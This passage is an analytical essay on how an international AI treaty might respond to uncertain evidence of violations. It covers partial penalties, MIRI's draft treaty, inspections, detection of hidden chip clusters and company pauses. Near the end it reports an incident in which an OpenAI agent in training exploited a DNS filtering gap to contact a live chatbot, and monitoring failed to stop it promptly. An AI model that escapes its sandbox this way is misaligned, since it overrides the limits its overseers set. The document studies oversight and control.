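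The drawback is that courts would punish more innocent people. Fisher replies that a short sentence harms an innocent person less than a long sentence does. That is true, but a short sentence also deters the guilty less, and in the previous section's model the two effects cancel. Suppose the treaty body imposes half a sanction on State A, which does half as much harm as a full sanction if State A is innocent and prevents half as much if it is guilty. The expected loss is 33.3, the same as for a full sanction or none, whereas an inspection lowers it to 13. At any other level of confidence, the loss from half a sanction is midway between the losses from a full sanction and from none, so either a full sanction or none is better than half.

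A mild penalty can be better than both a full sanction and no sanction only if the share of the benefit it brings is larger than the share of the harm it does. If it prevented 60 percent of the harm from a missed breach and did 30 percent of the harm of a false sanction, the expected loss at the warehouses would be 23.3. That is still worse than inspecting, but it would be the best choice if inspection were impossible. Fisher's point about the early years in prison is a reason to think that short sentences might have this advantage. But those years are also hard on innocent prisoners, so, as Fisher accepts, cutting a sentence reduces the harm to them by a smaller proportion than it reduces the sentence.

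### Objections to half a punishment

A court that halves a sentence because guilt is uncertain always gives the wrong punishment, since an innocent defendant deserves none and a guilty one deserves the full sentence. If each defendant in a group is 50 percent likely to be guilty, the court can give them all half a sentence and be half wrong every time, or choose between a full sentence and none for each and be completely wrong about half of them. People who believe that punishment must fit the crime will object to a court deliberately giving sentences it knows are wrong.

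Lando answers that courts already treat equally guilty people very differently, acquitting some and imprisoning others for years. Fisher adds that the evidence in the two cases may be almost the same. These replies show that the present system is also unfair, but they do not justify punishing somebody who is probably innocent. Fisher's scheme would not do so, because its penalties start at a preponderance of the evidence. Under it, State A would face no penalty for a one-in-three chance of a breach.

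Fisher takes more seriously the objection that lower standards give the state too much power to coerce people. The reply is that some crimes are systematically hard to prove, and banning them has little effect if courts insist on the highest standard. This is probably the best argument for partial penalties in an AI treaty, because a government that hides its computers inside a naval base may be able to keep the evidence weak indefinitely.

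But if half the proof is enough for half the penalty, officials have less reason to look for the rest. Lando concedes that an all-or-nothing standard may push prosecutors to discover the truth. American plea bargains suggest that the worry is realistic. Guilty pleas accounted for about 95 percent of felony convictions in a 2002 sample from the country's largest counties. Fisher counts plea bargaining as an existing form of graded punishment, because the sentences prosecutors offer depend partly on the strength of their case. Fisher also notes that a bargain frees prosecutors from gathering more evidence, which they might have found had the case gone to trial. Similarly, a treaty body might impose a modest penalty on State A that satisfies governments eager to see action, while nobody finds out what is in the warehouses.

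A light penalty also carries a stigma. If a court imposes a small fine for a killing, the public may treat the person fined as a killer, or may conclude that the court thinks killing is a minor matter. Fisher responds that the verdict should state how strong the proof was. Ordinary acquittals leave a stigma too, because "not guilty" covers both people who are clearly innocent and people whose guilt prosecutors almost proved. A graded verdict could clear the first group more convincingly. In international politics, though, a rival of State A would probably publicise the penalty without mentioning the strength of the proof.

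### An acquittal that leaves the case open

In *Justice in-between*, Picinali (2022) defends a verdict between guilty and not guilty that carries no sentence. The court would use this "conditional acquittal" when the evidence was strong but not strong enough to convict. The defendant would go free, but unlike after a full acquittal, prosecutors could try the case again if they found substantial new evidence.

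Leverick's (2023) review, *Federico Picinali, Justice In-Between*, explains that Picinali's argument for conditional acquittal rests on expected value. Within some range of probabilities of guilt, a conditional acquittal has a higher expected value than either a conviction or a full acquittal. Picinali gives no figures for the range, but requires the verdict to be harder on guilty people than on innocent ones. The threat of a retrial meets this condition because new incriminating evidence is more likely to turn up against somebody who committed the crime. A half sentence doesn't meet it because it lasts equally long for both, so a conditional acquittal can do better than the two ordinary verdicts even when half a punishment cannot.

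Leverick worries that juries might use the verdict as a "cop-out" to avoid a difficult decision. Picinali replies that choosing it often could be "perfectly rational", because a third option changes when the other two are justified. Leverick thinks this puts a lot of faith in jurors and suggests that the verdict may suit professional judges better. The verdict's wording would also matter in Europe, because the European Court of Human Rights has found that some courts violated the presumption of innocence by voicing suspicion about people who had been acquitted, for example when refusing them compensation.

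Leverick also criticises Picinali's rule for its effect on cases that look weak at first. A court acquitted one suspect in the murder of the London teenager Stephen Lawrence when the evidence was poor. Scientists later re-examined the forensic material with new techniques, and a second jury convicted him. Under Picinali's rule, the first verdict would have been a full acquittal, so there could have been no second trial. A treaty body should probably keep the right to reopen any case, including one it closed for lack of evidence.

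### What suspending a vote would achieve

An authority takes an investigative step because of what it may reveal, but imposes a partial penalty because it already half believes the accusation. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the authority would still have a reason to act if everybody knew in advance that the measure would reveal nothing. In that case, the Cleveland detective would have had no reason to pat the men down, and the treaty body would have no reason to send inspectors to the warehouses. A judge punishing someone on suspicion would still have the same reason to do so.

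Some treaties let their members suspend a state's voting rights. Suppose the members suspend State A's vote for a year because they think it has probably carried out a forbidden run. They learn nothing about the warehouses, and the computers keep running. The suspension is a mild extraordinary punishment, though it looks like an early step in a graded response because a vote is easy to restore. Being reversible doesn't make a measure useful for investigation, and the members may be just as unsure at the end of the year as they were at the start.

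The same measure works differently if State A can recover its vote by admitting inspectors. Courts do something similar when they jail a witness for contempt until the witness agrees to testify. An innocent state can end the suspension quickly, but a guilty one must expose itself to do so, so the burden falls mainly on violators, as Picinali's condition requires. The measure works less well if the warehouses are inside a naval base, because an innocent State A might rather lose its vote than reveal its military secrets.

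Members could also suspend State A's vote to punish it for turning inspectors away, a smaller offence that they can prove. German courts had a "punishment for disobedience" as well as one for suspicion. In practice the two are easy to confuse, since governments that cannot prove the forbidden run may punish the refusal much more harshly than it deserves. Members could check their motives by asking whether they would impose the same suspension on a state that refused entry but was not suspected of anything worse. The same question applies to the members of the chemical weapons treaty, who suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

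## The draft superintelligence treaty of 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has proposed what is probably the most detailed response ladder for AI so far. In November 2025 four of its researchers, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty aims to stop everyone from building AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until somebody knows how to do it safely, which the researchers think could take decades. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with much the same procedures but very different voting rules.

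The draft measures training runs in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. It bans runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also requires states to keep large clusters of AI chips in declared facilities, where inspectors can monitor them. This applies to any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

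The rule about clusters makes State A's warehouses an easier case. Under the treaty imagined so far, inspectors had to work out what the computers were doing. Under the draft, a large cluster of AI chips in an undeclared building is itself a violation, so State A could not defend itself by showing that the chips were running small, allowed jobs. A cryptocurrency mine full of specialised mining machines would still be permitted. Inspectors can recognise a chip much more easily than they can reconstruct a deleted computation, so they should make fewer mistakes.

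### From a question to an inspection

Suppose State B has seen the satellite pictures and the power data. Article XI lets any party raise a concern about another's compliance, and it sets no minimum level of evidence. State B notifies State A, the head of the treaty's technical body, and the Executive Council that governs the agreement. State A must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure.

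If the explanation is unconvincing, State B can take the matter to the Executive Council. The council may ask the technical body to compile documents, hold closed technical meetings and recommend a solution. State B can also request a challenge inspection under Article X, which requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". State B doesn't have to ask a question first, so the council could send inspectors without the five days' warning that a question gives.

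Once the council calls an inspection, State A has 24 hours to grant access. During that time other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. This should stop State A from driving the chips away, but it wouldn't stop it from sending a finished model out over a network. Both State A and State B must approve the inspectors, and the technical body keeps lists of people the parties have already accepted for them to choose from.

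The council may order at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country, unless it changes the limit. The cap protects innocent states from harassment, but it also gives a cheating state a reason to build decoys. Suppose State A had 60 suspicious sites, with a real run at one of them. If inspectors visited 20 sites at random and had an 80 percent chance of recognising a breach at the right one, they would have about a 27 percent chance of finding the run.

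### Deadlines and the speed of a training run

If the council decides on the day it receives the case, inspectors can enter the warehouses about six days after State B's notice. Entry could take much longer, because Article XI sets deadlines for the accused state but none for the council.

Six days is very fast for diplomacy, but it is long enough for a large cluster to do a great deal of computation. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and the same assumptions give the times below for larger clusters. The middle column reflects their view of how hard it is to find data centres of each size.

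| Cluster size, in H100s | Difficulty of finding it | Time to reach the prohibited level |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months |

The procedure therefore leaves very little time to deal with large clusters, which are hard to hide, but plenty for small ones, which may escape notice. State A's 200 megawatts could power roughly 100,000 H100s. If those chips had been training one model for all seven weeks, the run would already have used about 400 times the limit, and six more days would add about 50 times the limit.

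The draft provides some protection against this by setting the limit below the level at which its authors expect AI to become dangerous. The limit is about a third of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025. A state that has just crossed it has probably not built anything catastrophic yet, so stopping that state six days later may still be in time. A cluster of 1,000 chips would take weeks to use up this margin, but one of 100,000 chips would use it up within a day or so.

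The deadlines are also meant to restrain the accuser. The authors say they chose an "aggressive timeline" in the hope that parties will wait for a ruling before they attack a suspected site, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. The hope is reasonable if State B thinks the run will last for months, but State B has little reason to wait if it thinks the run will finish within days, before inspectors arrive.

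### The evidence each step requires

If the council decides that a state has violated the agreement, it can require more monitoring or tighter restrictions, make the state give up its AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what Article XII calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, chip seizures, and military strikes on data centres.

State B can act without that recommendation. Under Article XII, any party may take Protective Actions if it has "credible evidence" that somebody is developing, or is about to develop, superintelligence in violation of the agreement.

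| Response | Who decides | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of concern | Any party | None specified |
| Challenge inspection | Executive Council | "Credible information" |
| Extra monitoring, surrender of hardware, call for sanctions | Executive Council | A breach finding |
| Cyberattack, seizure or military strike | Any party | "Credible evidence" |

In the draft treaty, a more severe response doesn't necessarily require more confidence. The sample ladder required 10 percent confidence to put a meter on State A's power line and 99 percent to attack. Under the draft, the council can order extra monitoring under Article XI only after it has found a violation, while a single state can bomb the warehouses without any finding. States can still watch from outside, since Article X forbids them to hide from one another's satellites. But it is odd to require a finding for monitoring and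 not for an attack, and a redraft could easily let the council order extra monitoring on the same evidence as an inspection.

Much also depends on the word "credible". The definitions in the web version cover how to count operations and compare chips, but not how strong evidence must be to count as credible. Evidence suggesting a one-in-three chance of a breach might satisfy one government but not another. "Credible information" and "credible evidence" may be meant to differ, but the draft does not explain how.

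The condition for force is also narrower on paper because it requires evidence of activities "aimed at" superintelligence, whereas an inspection requires information about "dangerous AI activities", which include many preliminary steps. A presumption in the definitions removes much of this difference. In the web version, unauthorised AI development above the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". State B would therefore need credible evidence of an oversized run, but no evidence of its purpose. The presumption avoids a hopeless argument about intentions, but it also treats a laboratory that slightly exceeds the limit while training a weather model like one racing to build a superintelligence, unless the technical body has exempted the weather model.

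Article XII requires any response to be necessary and proportionate, with force as a last resort. Except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", states must first try measures such as trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker must publish its reasons and stop when the danger has passed, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. However, the article also cites the "scale and speed" of the threat to justify pre-emptive action. If a large cluster can break the limit in three hours, a government could describe almost any suspected run at such a site as time-sensitive.

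The authors argue that states attack weapons programmes whether or not a treaty mentions such attacks, and that writing the threat down makes it a better deterrent and allows the treaty to limit it. Under the draft, a state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves.

Someone who shares MIRI's view of the stakes might think the low standard is correct. Suppose a strike on innocent warehouses causes 1,000 units of harm, twenty times as much as the wrongful sanction in the earlier model, and a missed breach causes 10,000. If State B can only strike or wait, striking has the lower expected harm whenever the chance of a breach exceeds about 9 percent.

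Inspections change this a great deal. If inspectors arrive in time, detect 80 percent of breaches and raise false alarms in 10 percent of innocent cases, striking without inspecting is better only when the probability of a breach is above about 31 percent. If they detect 99 percent of breaches, the threshold rises to about 90 percent. These figures assume that a strike always works and does no harm when the target is guilty, so the real thresholds should be higher. On these figures, the warehouses, at 33 percent, are just above the 31 percent threshold. For people who expect a missed breach to be catastrophic, whether they should bomb a site that is probably innocent can therefore depend on how sensitive the inspection is.

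### Switching off chips that nobody can verify

Article VII lets inspectors monitor how declared clusters use their chips. If the technical body judges that its methods cannot provide "sufficient assurance" that the chips are not doing forbidden work, the operator must switch them off, even if nobody has found or suspects a breach. The body must then keep checking that the chips stay off. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes this as shutting the facility down.

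Under Article VII, chips stay idle until somebody can show that they are being used properly, so uncertainty counts against the chip owner. In an ordinary dispute, uncertainty helps the accused, whose chips keep running while the accuser looks for proof. If "sufficient assurance" meant 95 percent confidence that a site was compliant, the technical body would stop the computing whenever the chance of a breach was above 5 percent, whereas the sample ladder allowed a suspension only when that chance reached 60 percent.

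A good argument for such a strict rule is that it gives the chips' owner a reason to share what it knows, since unresolved doubt leads to a halt. The owner knows what the chips are doing and can offer records, access or new monitoring equipment, while outsiders have to guess. The rule also protects the owner's reputation, because a halt that applies to every unverifiable site is not an accusation.

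The step is reversible but expensive. At the paper's price for 16 H100s, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion. The paper gives AI chips an expected life of only a few years. If they last four, each idle month wastes about $65 million worth of hardware, not counting lost customers. A treaty could reduce the burden by compensating owners whom inspectors later clear, but it would need a source of funding.

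Innocent owners also cannot always end the halt themselves. If a reliable method of verification exists, they can accept it and resume work, so the burden falls mainly on violators, as it does when a state can recover its vote by admitting inspectors. Without such a method, innocent owners remain halted along with violators.

That could happen often. Scher and colleagues think inspectors can tell fairly easily whether a cluster is training a new model. They are much less sure that anyone can check what an existing model is being used for, such as research into better AI, and warn that this may become impossible as models improve. This did not worry them much in August 2025, because the models of the time did not seem clearly capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the same rule might now require many more chips to stay switched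 off.

Switching chips off offers a way around one of the hardest problems in the earlier model, the state that refuses inspection to protect its military secrets. Suppose State A's chips are in a declared facility on a naval base. State A may have to reveal a good deal about the base to show that the chips are doing permitted work, but it may only need to let someone read a power meter to show that they are off. Article VII already allows less physical access at sensitive sites, although the draft acknowledges that other states may find this unfair.

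It does much less about the original warehouses, because Article VII covers only declared clusters. The technical body has nothing to switch off there until inspectors get in or State A admits to having chips on site. State B still has to get the council to approve an inspection.

### What a veto removes

In the version by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council at first has only two members, the United States and China. It needs consensus for any positive decision, including approval of a challenge inspection. Each member can also veto decisions of the technical body, presumably including an order to switch off chips. The article on voting makes no exception for a member under suspicion.

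The web version has a 15-member council, with a seat for each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. *Article X* on the same website allows a majority of the council to approve an inspection, so eight votes would be enough and no single country could block an inspection.

A veto blocks most of the intermediate responses to a suspected breach. Suppose State A is a close ally of China, and China vetoes an inspection. State B can still ask its question and get an answer within five days. But it cannot get inspectors into the warehouses or obtain a breach finding, and without that finding the council cannot order extra monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. State B can still restrict its own trade with State A or attack it, because neither requires a vote.

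This again leaves a choice between acting on weak evidence and doing nothing, except that acting now means using force instead of imposing a sanction. In the example above, good inspections raised the threshold for a strike to 90 percent. If a veto blocks them and trade restrictions work too slowly, the threshold falls back to 9 percent. By using its veto, China would protect its ally from an intrusive visit but make an attack on that ally look more reasonable.

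If the suspected site is in China or the United States, State B is more likely to do nothing, because striking a nuclear-armed country could start a war as bad as the breach the strike was meant to stop. If the two harms were equal, the threshold for a strike would rise to 50 percent, and few governments would attack even then. The same veto could therefore lead treaty members to use force too quickly against weak states and act too slowly against strong ones.

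The veto would also weaken the safeguard against wrongful attacks. Parties agree not to retaliate against Protective Actions that meet the treaty's conditions, and an innocent State A would have to rely on the council to rule afterwards that an attack had not met them. If the attacker was the United States or China, it could block that ruling. In the web version, *Article XII* also requires the council to report each attack to a conference of all the treaty's members, so the victim's case would at least reach states beyond the great powers.

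American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval before a declared training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations can start, so a disagreement between them stops the run. In a challenge inspection, a disagreement blocks the inspection, which favours the suspect. A treaty could apply the training rule's default to inspections, for example by letting an inspection go ahead unless the council voted to cancel it within a day.

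A majority vote would allow better graded responses, but only if the great powers accept it, and the United States and China might not. The draft gives these two countries so much control for a serious reason. No AI agreement is viable without both of them, and powerful states will join only if it serves their security. According to the notes to the web version, a stronger central organisation requires more trust and may be politically impossible.

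The two countries would also depend less on inspections than other members would. Each would run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body collects, including whistleblowers' reports and monitoring data. American officials might therefore be fairly sure about State A even after a Chinese veto, but a smaller State B would have to decide whether to believe them.

### Sabotage and trade pressure

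Two other proposals suggest ways to put increasing pressure on a rival's AI programme. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a form of deterrence in which states avoid pursuing destabilising AI projects because they expect rivals to sabotage them. The authors deny calling for attacks. They compare their work to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence and argue that a carefully maintained threat can prevent escalation.

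"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a ladder of responses that runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to possible strikes on data centres. The steps are ordered by severity, but none is tied to a level of confidence that a breach has occurred. Espionage does gather information, which could help a government avoid sabotaging an innocent project. But a state that is only one-third sure of a breach gets no guidance on whether to keep spying or start interfering with a data centre's cooling system. Covert sabotage is an especially risky response to weak evidence, because a government that hides its attack never has to defend the evidence for it. The draft treaty reduces this risk by requiring attackers to publish their reasons.

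Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, propose economic pressure instead. They argue that China will never accept a deal to slow AI development if it leaves China permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle China to bring it into an agreement that binds both countries. The threat is meant to secure a deal in the first place, and everybody could see if China refused, so Washington would need no threshold of confidence to respond.

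Trade restrictions imposed over a suspected breach of such a deal would, like the suspension of a vote, be punishment on suspicion unless Washington offered to lift them in return for access. They might look like a natural early response because a government can apply them in small amounts and undo them more easily than a strike.

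## What inspectors and AI developers can do before a breach is proved

Trade restrictions would hurt State A without revealing what its computers were doing, so a treaty body needs early steps that apply to data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several for cases where the evidence is ambiguous. Inspectors would begin by asking for clarification. They could then inspect the suspicious site more closely, switch to more intrusive methods and, in an emergency, demand that the state turn off some or all of its declared clusters during the inquiry.

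### Checking a larger sample

Inspectors cannot check every chip, computing job and employee in a country, so they would normally check a random sample. If something looks wrong at a site, they could check a much larger sample there for a few weeks, for example by interviewing more staff or rerunning more of the site's recorded jobs on computers they trust.

Suppose State A has hidden a forbidden run inside a declared cluster, where it makes up 1 percent of the recorded jobs. The table shows the chance that inspectors who pick jobs at random will find at least one forbidden job.

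| Jobs rerun | If inspectors recognise every forbidden job | If they recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |

A treaty body would not have the resources to rerun 300 jobs at every cluster, but it could do so at one cluster for a month. The larger sample makes a weak check strong if State A has not disguised the forbidden jobs, but the check still misses them about three times in four if State A has disguised them well.

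The paper argues that a focused investigation at least partly resolves the ambiguity, whether or not it finds anything. How much it resolves depends on how reliably inspectors recognise forbidden jobs. If the chance of a forbidden run in the cluster was initially one in three, 300 clean results lower it to about 2 percent when inspectors recognise every such job, but only to 27 percent when they recognise one in ten.

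Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with relatively little preparation. Monitoring devices in and around the chips need substantial research first; without it, according to the paper, cheats would probably find ways round them. Interviews work only if the people who know the secret lie badly, and whistleblowing depends on how many of those people there are and how loyal they feel. A treaty body set up now would have to rely mostly on interviews, whistleblowers and its members' spies.

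Inspectors could also set their technical tests to output more information. A test that returns only yes or no best protects State A's secrets. A longer output may explain an anomaly, but even a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm. Inspectors could go further and read State A's code themselves, but this would sacrifice confidentiality.

The paper's final option is a partial penalty, meant to deter a state from splitting one large violation into several ambiguous ones. This would punish a state on suspicion, but repeated alerts can strengthen the case. If State A sets off five unrelated alerts, each with a one-in-three chance of being a real breach, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one is real. If all five come from the same group of buildings, and a single cryptocurrency company might explain them all, the chance is still one in three. The treaty body should find out whether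 the alerts share a cause before it penalises anyone.

### Pausing declared clusters

A verified pause assures other states that State A is not using its declared clusters for a forbidden run while the pause lasts. The paper warns that a pause could have a high economic cost. A pause also leaves two large gaps, because inspectors can't tell from idle chips what those chips did before the pause or what other chips are doing elsewhere.

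Suppose the chance of a breach is one in three, and a forbidden run, if there is one, is equally likely to be at a declared site or a hidden one. Pausing the declared clusters halves the chance that a run is under way, to about 17 percent, but the chance that State A has already broken the treaty stays at one in three. Even a perfect audit of the declared clusters that found nothing would lower that chance only to 20 percent.

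A state with a hidden cluster may also accept a pause more readily than an innocent state, because its most important work can continue there. Agreeing to a pause is therefore poor evidence of innocence. The mandatory switch-off in MIRI's draft treaty would not reach a hidden cluster either.

### Finding clusters that nobody has declared

The smaller a hidden cluster is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines the size below which each detection method stops working. It measures facilities by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

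| Size, in H100s | Power | Cooling visible from outside | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Little else, because few buildings so small have such equipment |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any commercial building |

The smallest of these facilities fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. In one test on satellite images, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

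Power records are also less useful for finding small clusters than large data centres. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. But millions of commercial customers use about as much power as a 100-chip cluster. A search that wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent sites would produce about 10 false leads among 1,000 large sites and 10,000 among a million small ones.

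Large sites are easier to notice but can still be hard to identify. The US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. State A's warehouses, at 200 megawatts, would not stand out among them.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors cannot rule out even hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. Inspectors could also use sales records. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

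The best protection against small hidden clusters may therefore have to begin long before any suspicion. Only a handful of firms can make advanced AI chips, so a treaty body could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored building. If that worked, it would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Without such records, more of the sites that matter will become too small to find, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous AI model requires. In the earlier model, inspections can stop being worthwhile when detection is weak.

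### What an inspection costs the inspected state

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but every visit was also an opportunity to spy. The two countries had other disagreements too, but the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

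Daley uses this history to argue that access to AI facilities could be just as hard to agree on. Although a single report on chip use may look harmless, a series of them can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computers are, especially to a rival who combines the reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power data. The inspected state also has to consider what future AI systems might extract from data the inspectors have kept.

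Daley describes a loop in which each side's reasonable reaction makes things worse. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, so other states become less sure that it is complying. They demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily break the loop, because tools that detect a forbidden run can also uncover secrets.

An early step can therefore be more burdensome than it looks. Rerunning 300 jobs instead of 20 takes the treaty body some extra staff time and computing power, but it also lets outsiders see fifteen times as many of State A's jobs. In the earlier model, inspecting the warehouses was worthwhile only if the total burden stayed below about 23 units. Nobody outside State A's government can tell whether the harm from leaked secrets would exceed that, and State A has a reason to exaggerate it. A state with a lot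 to hide might even prefer a month's pause, despite its looking harsher, because it would reveal less.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitoring systems should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else they could reveal, and the inspected state should be able to check what the systems collected, kept and passed on. Before a treaty relied on such a system, engineers would test how much it leaked when inspectors asked many questions or combined the answers with other data. This test matters a great deal for a response ladder because focused sampling relies on many questions. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. Daley accepts that these results do not show filterability would work against a hostile state, and that filterability could not limit what intelligence agencies learn by other means.

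Daley also calls for a rapid challenge process and "graduated consequences", with the parties agreeing in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. Daley gives two examples of such consequences, enhanced inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access. Enhanced inspection could settle whether State A has cheated, but losing market access, like losing a vote, could easily become a punishment based on suspicion.

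Neither the United States nor China has accepted any such scheme. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum, describes three complementary ways to check claims about AI, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The researchers, who include Americans and Chinese, write that these methods vary in maturity and that finding "practical, mutually acceptable arrangements" will take more research, testing and work with governments and industry. The two countries could agree on a ladder of responses much sooner, but its information-gathering steps would then depend on methods that neither side had tried on the other.

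### Anthropic's precautionary safeguards

AI companies have some experience acting on uncertain evidence about their own models. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with stricter safeguards than the company had applied to any earlier model. Anthropic said it had not established that the model needed them, but its tests could no longer clearly rule this out, as they had for previous models. It feared that Claude could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

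Anthropic made the decision itself, under a policy that at the time left such judgements to the chief executive and a designated safety officer. The safeguards made the model's weights harder to steal and stopped it from helping with a narrow range of weapons-related work. They caused very little disruption, because the release went ahead and most customers had no reason to ask about those subjects. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further evaluation showed that the model had not reached the dangerous level.

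Anthropic's decision shows that a precaution can cause little disruption when it targets one kind of harm and leaves everything else running. It also shows that a developer can act without proof of danger, since Anthropic acted because it could not prove the model was safe. The safeguards reduced the harm the model could do if it was dangerous, but they did not help determine whether it was. Anthropic could accept this uncertainty because it could sell the model in the meantime, while an operator whose chips stood idle would be far less willing to wait for an answer.

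### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

OpenAI stopped much more of its work. On 20 September 2026, one of its AI agents in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, not the live internet. The agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

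OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a rule for the most serious alerts. These go to the company's safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under both this rule and the draft treaty's switch-off rule, doubt is a reason to halt the training run.

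In *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, a Beijing News report, 罗 (2026) recounts that monitoring caught the agent within 15 minutes, but the planned automatic stop failed to run. Staff were confused about whether to pause, and someone shut the run down by hand two and a half hours later. Monitoring had also failed to properly flag earlier attempts to reach outside services, and the system for detecting such unusual traffic did not cover that training environment.

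OpenAI controlled the building, the computers and the logs, so it didn't need to negotiate for access, but it still took longer to decide what to do than to detect the problem. In two and a half hours, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could do most of the computing that MIRI's draft treaty allows for a whole training run. A treaty body would hesitate too, and would have many more people to consult, so it should decide in advance who may order a stop and what happens if nobody with that authority can be reached.

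After one run went wrong, OpenAI also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with software tools. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," the company wrote in its incident report, as quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), and that assumption had failed. OpenAI had clear evidence against the first run but only reason to doubt that the other activities were safe, so the wider pause is a better example of a response to suspicion.

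Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group normally recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. No outside body had to approve the pause or its end.

OpenAI set two conditions for lifting the pause: confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further simulated attacks on the system. It announced the wider pause in late September and said on 23 October that it had resumed training and barred internet access for its frontier runs, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports.

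These conditions were narrow enough for OpenAI to meet them within about four weeks. By mid-September, OpenAI had found about two dozen cases of misbehaviour by its agents, and 罗 reports that a full review would take months. Waiting for that review might have extended the pause into 2027. A treaty could likewise tie the end of a suspension to the particular danger that justified it, while the wider inquiry continued.

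### How cheap and reversible the pause was

The public hardly noticed the pause in training. ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for software developers kept running, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The effects inside the company were larger. OpenAI decided never to restart the run that had escaped its restrictions and to begin a new one, so it lost whatever that run had achieved. Stopping the other runs was much easier to undo because they could continue afterwards.

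OpenAI has not said what the September pause cost, but its August account gives some idea. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company delayed some of its research and, for two weeks, stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It reported that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It reviewed each computing job separately, let some resume early under new controls and gave priority to safety research. Inspectors could also lift a treaty pause job by job, which would spare innocent operators some of the expense and delay.

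Monitoring is expensive even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. For 100,000 H100s running models full time, that would mean another 20,000 chips, worth about $600 million at 2025 prices. An alert within 15 minutes is possible only if monitoring runs continuously, so the first steps after a suspected breach can look cheap when most of the money has already been spent.

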